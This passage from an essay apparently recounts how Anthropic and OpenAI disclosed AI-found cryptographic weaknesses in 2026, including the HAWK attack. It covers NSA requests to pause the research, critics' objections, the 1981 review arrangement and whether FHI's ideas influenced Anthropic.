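### HAWK, an attack that Anthropic published

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to look for mathematical weaknesses in cryptography. A weakness in an encryption method affects every program that uses it, even programs that implement it correctly.

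One of its targets was HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard that would resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most signature methods now in use. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found a much better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

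The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. Earlier researchers had shown that such a symmetry would help an attacker but had not found a usable one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended, which would remove much of its appeal.

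Anthropic told the designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and companies. On 28 July, at most about eight weeks later, it published the full method with demonstration code and notified the public mailing list for the standard. The same day, it also published an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind.

This was close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, and Anthropic called it "responsible disclosure". The people choosing a standard needed the details, which were of almost no use to an attacker because nobody was using HAWK yet. Outsiders could also check the result easily. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a researcher with an attack like this can send the code to others, who can watch it recover keys.

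Anthropic ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that endangered systems in use. It thought academia, government and industry would need to answer together. The question may already have been a practical one by then, since private talks about such weaknesses began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

### The weaknesses that nobody has named

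On 2 December three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, separately urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

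Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant encryption. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

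HAWK was treated differently from these weaknesses mainly because it was still a proposal, which its designers could change or abandon. When a method is already in use, every bank, browser maker and government office that relies on it has to install a replacement. As with the master-key flaw of 2003, there is no quick patch. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years replacing their own encryption and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Even a 90-day period that started on 5 December would end on 5 March, possibly before either company had finished.

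The secrecy is also incomplete, because the announcement showed skilled mathematicians that there was something to find and narrowed the search by excluding the new standards. Bostrom called this an idea hazard, and RFPolicy had warned of the same problem. The government and the companies presumably accepted this risk because few organizations would replace their encryption quickly without being told why.

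According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The public has to take much of this on trust because, unlike with HAWK, there is no code that readers can run to check whether the claim is exaggerated.

### The government's part

The companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when. VandeHei reports that Google had also made progress, though less, and that the administration asked the companies to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

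The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story that relies on two unnamed people, reports that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less certain that every company had paused. According to Reuters, the NSA was also considering rules that would let it see any significant findings first, require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and limit what paying customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

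This makes the December case a poor test of what AI companies would do by themselves. They seem to have reported the weaknesses by choice, but they withheld the details after consulting closely with an agency that wanted them withheld. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to treat "who sees what when" as its decision. He may well believe this, but he also had little to gain from a quarrel with the NSA.

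VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, some apparent company restraint may be compliance with government requests. None of the four explanations for release restraint really covers that. Biosecurity rules come closest, because governments acted there too, though mostly through research grants.

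### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, objected to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure where people need time to respond to a discovery, but not slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have openly tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure which methods are safe. She also argued that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this gives her no obvious reason to prefer one side.

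Her argument is strongest if foreign laboratories are only a few months behind, because a pause would then deprive defenders of knowledge and gain them little time. If those laboratories are years behind and would find it easier to steal an attack than to discover one, continuing the research creates the attack that officials fear will be stolen. A pause until banks and governments have replaced the weak methods might then be worthwhile. The public does not know which is true, and the NSA may not know either.

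Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument approvingly in their statement. If Reuters' sources are right, both had already paused the kind of research she did not want slowed. The companies may have gone along with the NSA reluctantly and used the statement to object politely.

Christopher Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and security, also objected to the secrecy. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that telling the companies to stop is unwise and will not work. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He would also rather hear from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, than from the NSA. His concern about the NSA is reasonable, because an agency that reads other countries' messages can benefit from a weakness that stays secret. However, the NSA publicly called for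 the weak methods to be replaced, which suggests that it was not simply trying to preserve them, though it could have both aims.

### An older form of review

The NSA had previously asked for a first look at cryptography research. In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing in a field that governments had largely kept to themselves. In 1977, an NSA employee warned a professional society that discussing the subject at an international conference might break export law. The following year, the government placed a secrecy order on a patent application by the computer scientist George Davida, then withdrew it after protests.

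The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted a more orderly arrangement. The American Council on Education convened a group of academics and an NSA representative, and in 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system. Researchers could send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency could ask them to change a paper or not publish it. An author who disagreed could appeal to an advisory committee, and nobody had to comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the restraints would damage research without protecting national security. In 1982 Inman suggested that scientists in other fields consider similar reviews.

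The arrangement, made 24 years before FHI opened, already included the idea that a researcher might show a dangerous result to a trusted body before publishing and agree to withhold part of it. The 2026 proposals go further because they would restrict who may do the research and what a commercial model may help with. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI had the earlier system in mind, but the NSA had its own experience to draw on and did not need to get the idea of early review from FHI.

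### The absence of FHI

Across the two Glasswing posts, its account of the HAWK attack and the joint statement, Anthropic refers to the 90-day convention, responsible disclosure and the cryptographers' custom of testing a method by trying to break it. It does not mention FHI, Bostrom, information hazards or the unilateralist's curse in any of them.

The lack of any mention of FHI or its terms in the four documents is very weak evidence about why Anthropic acted, because companies rarely cite philosophers in announcements to customers and officials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of at least one mention was 10 percent if FHI's ideas had influenced the decisions and 2 percent if they had not. Finding no mention multiplies the odds of influence by 90/98, or about 0.92, so a historian who began at 50 percent would end at 48 percent. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had known FHI's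 work for about nine years by then, and they could have absorbed an idea so thoroughly that they no longer associated it with anyone.

The omission is stronger evidence against the claim that FHI supplied the vocabulary, because borrowed vocabulary would have to appear somewhere. In 2026 Anthropic had a model it considered dangerous, findings it wanted to keep secret and good reason to explain itself, and it used the language of computer security.

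One theme in the Glasswing posts recalls the existential-risk community. Anthropic expected less careful developers to have similar models soon and wanted institutions to adopt new habits before then. OpenAI's staff gave a similar reason for withholding GPT-2, when the danger was mostly in the future. By April 2026 the flaws were real and attackers were already looking for them, so a security engineer unconcerned with existential risk could have reached the same conclusion.
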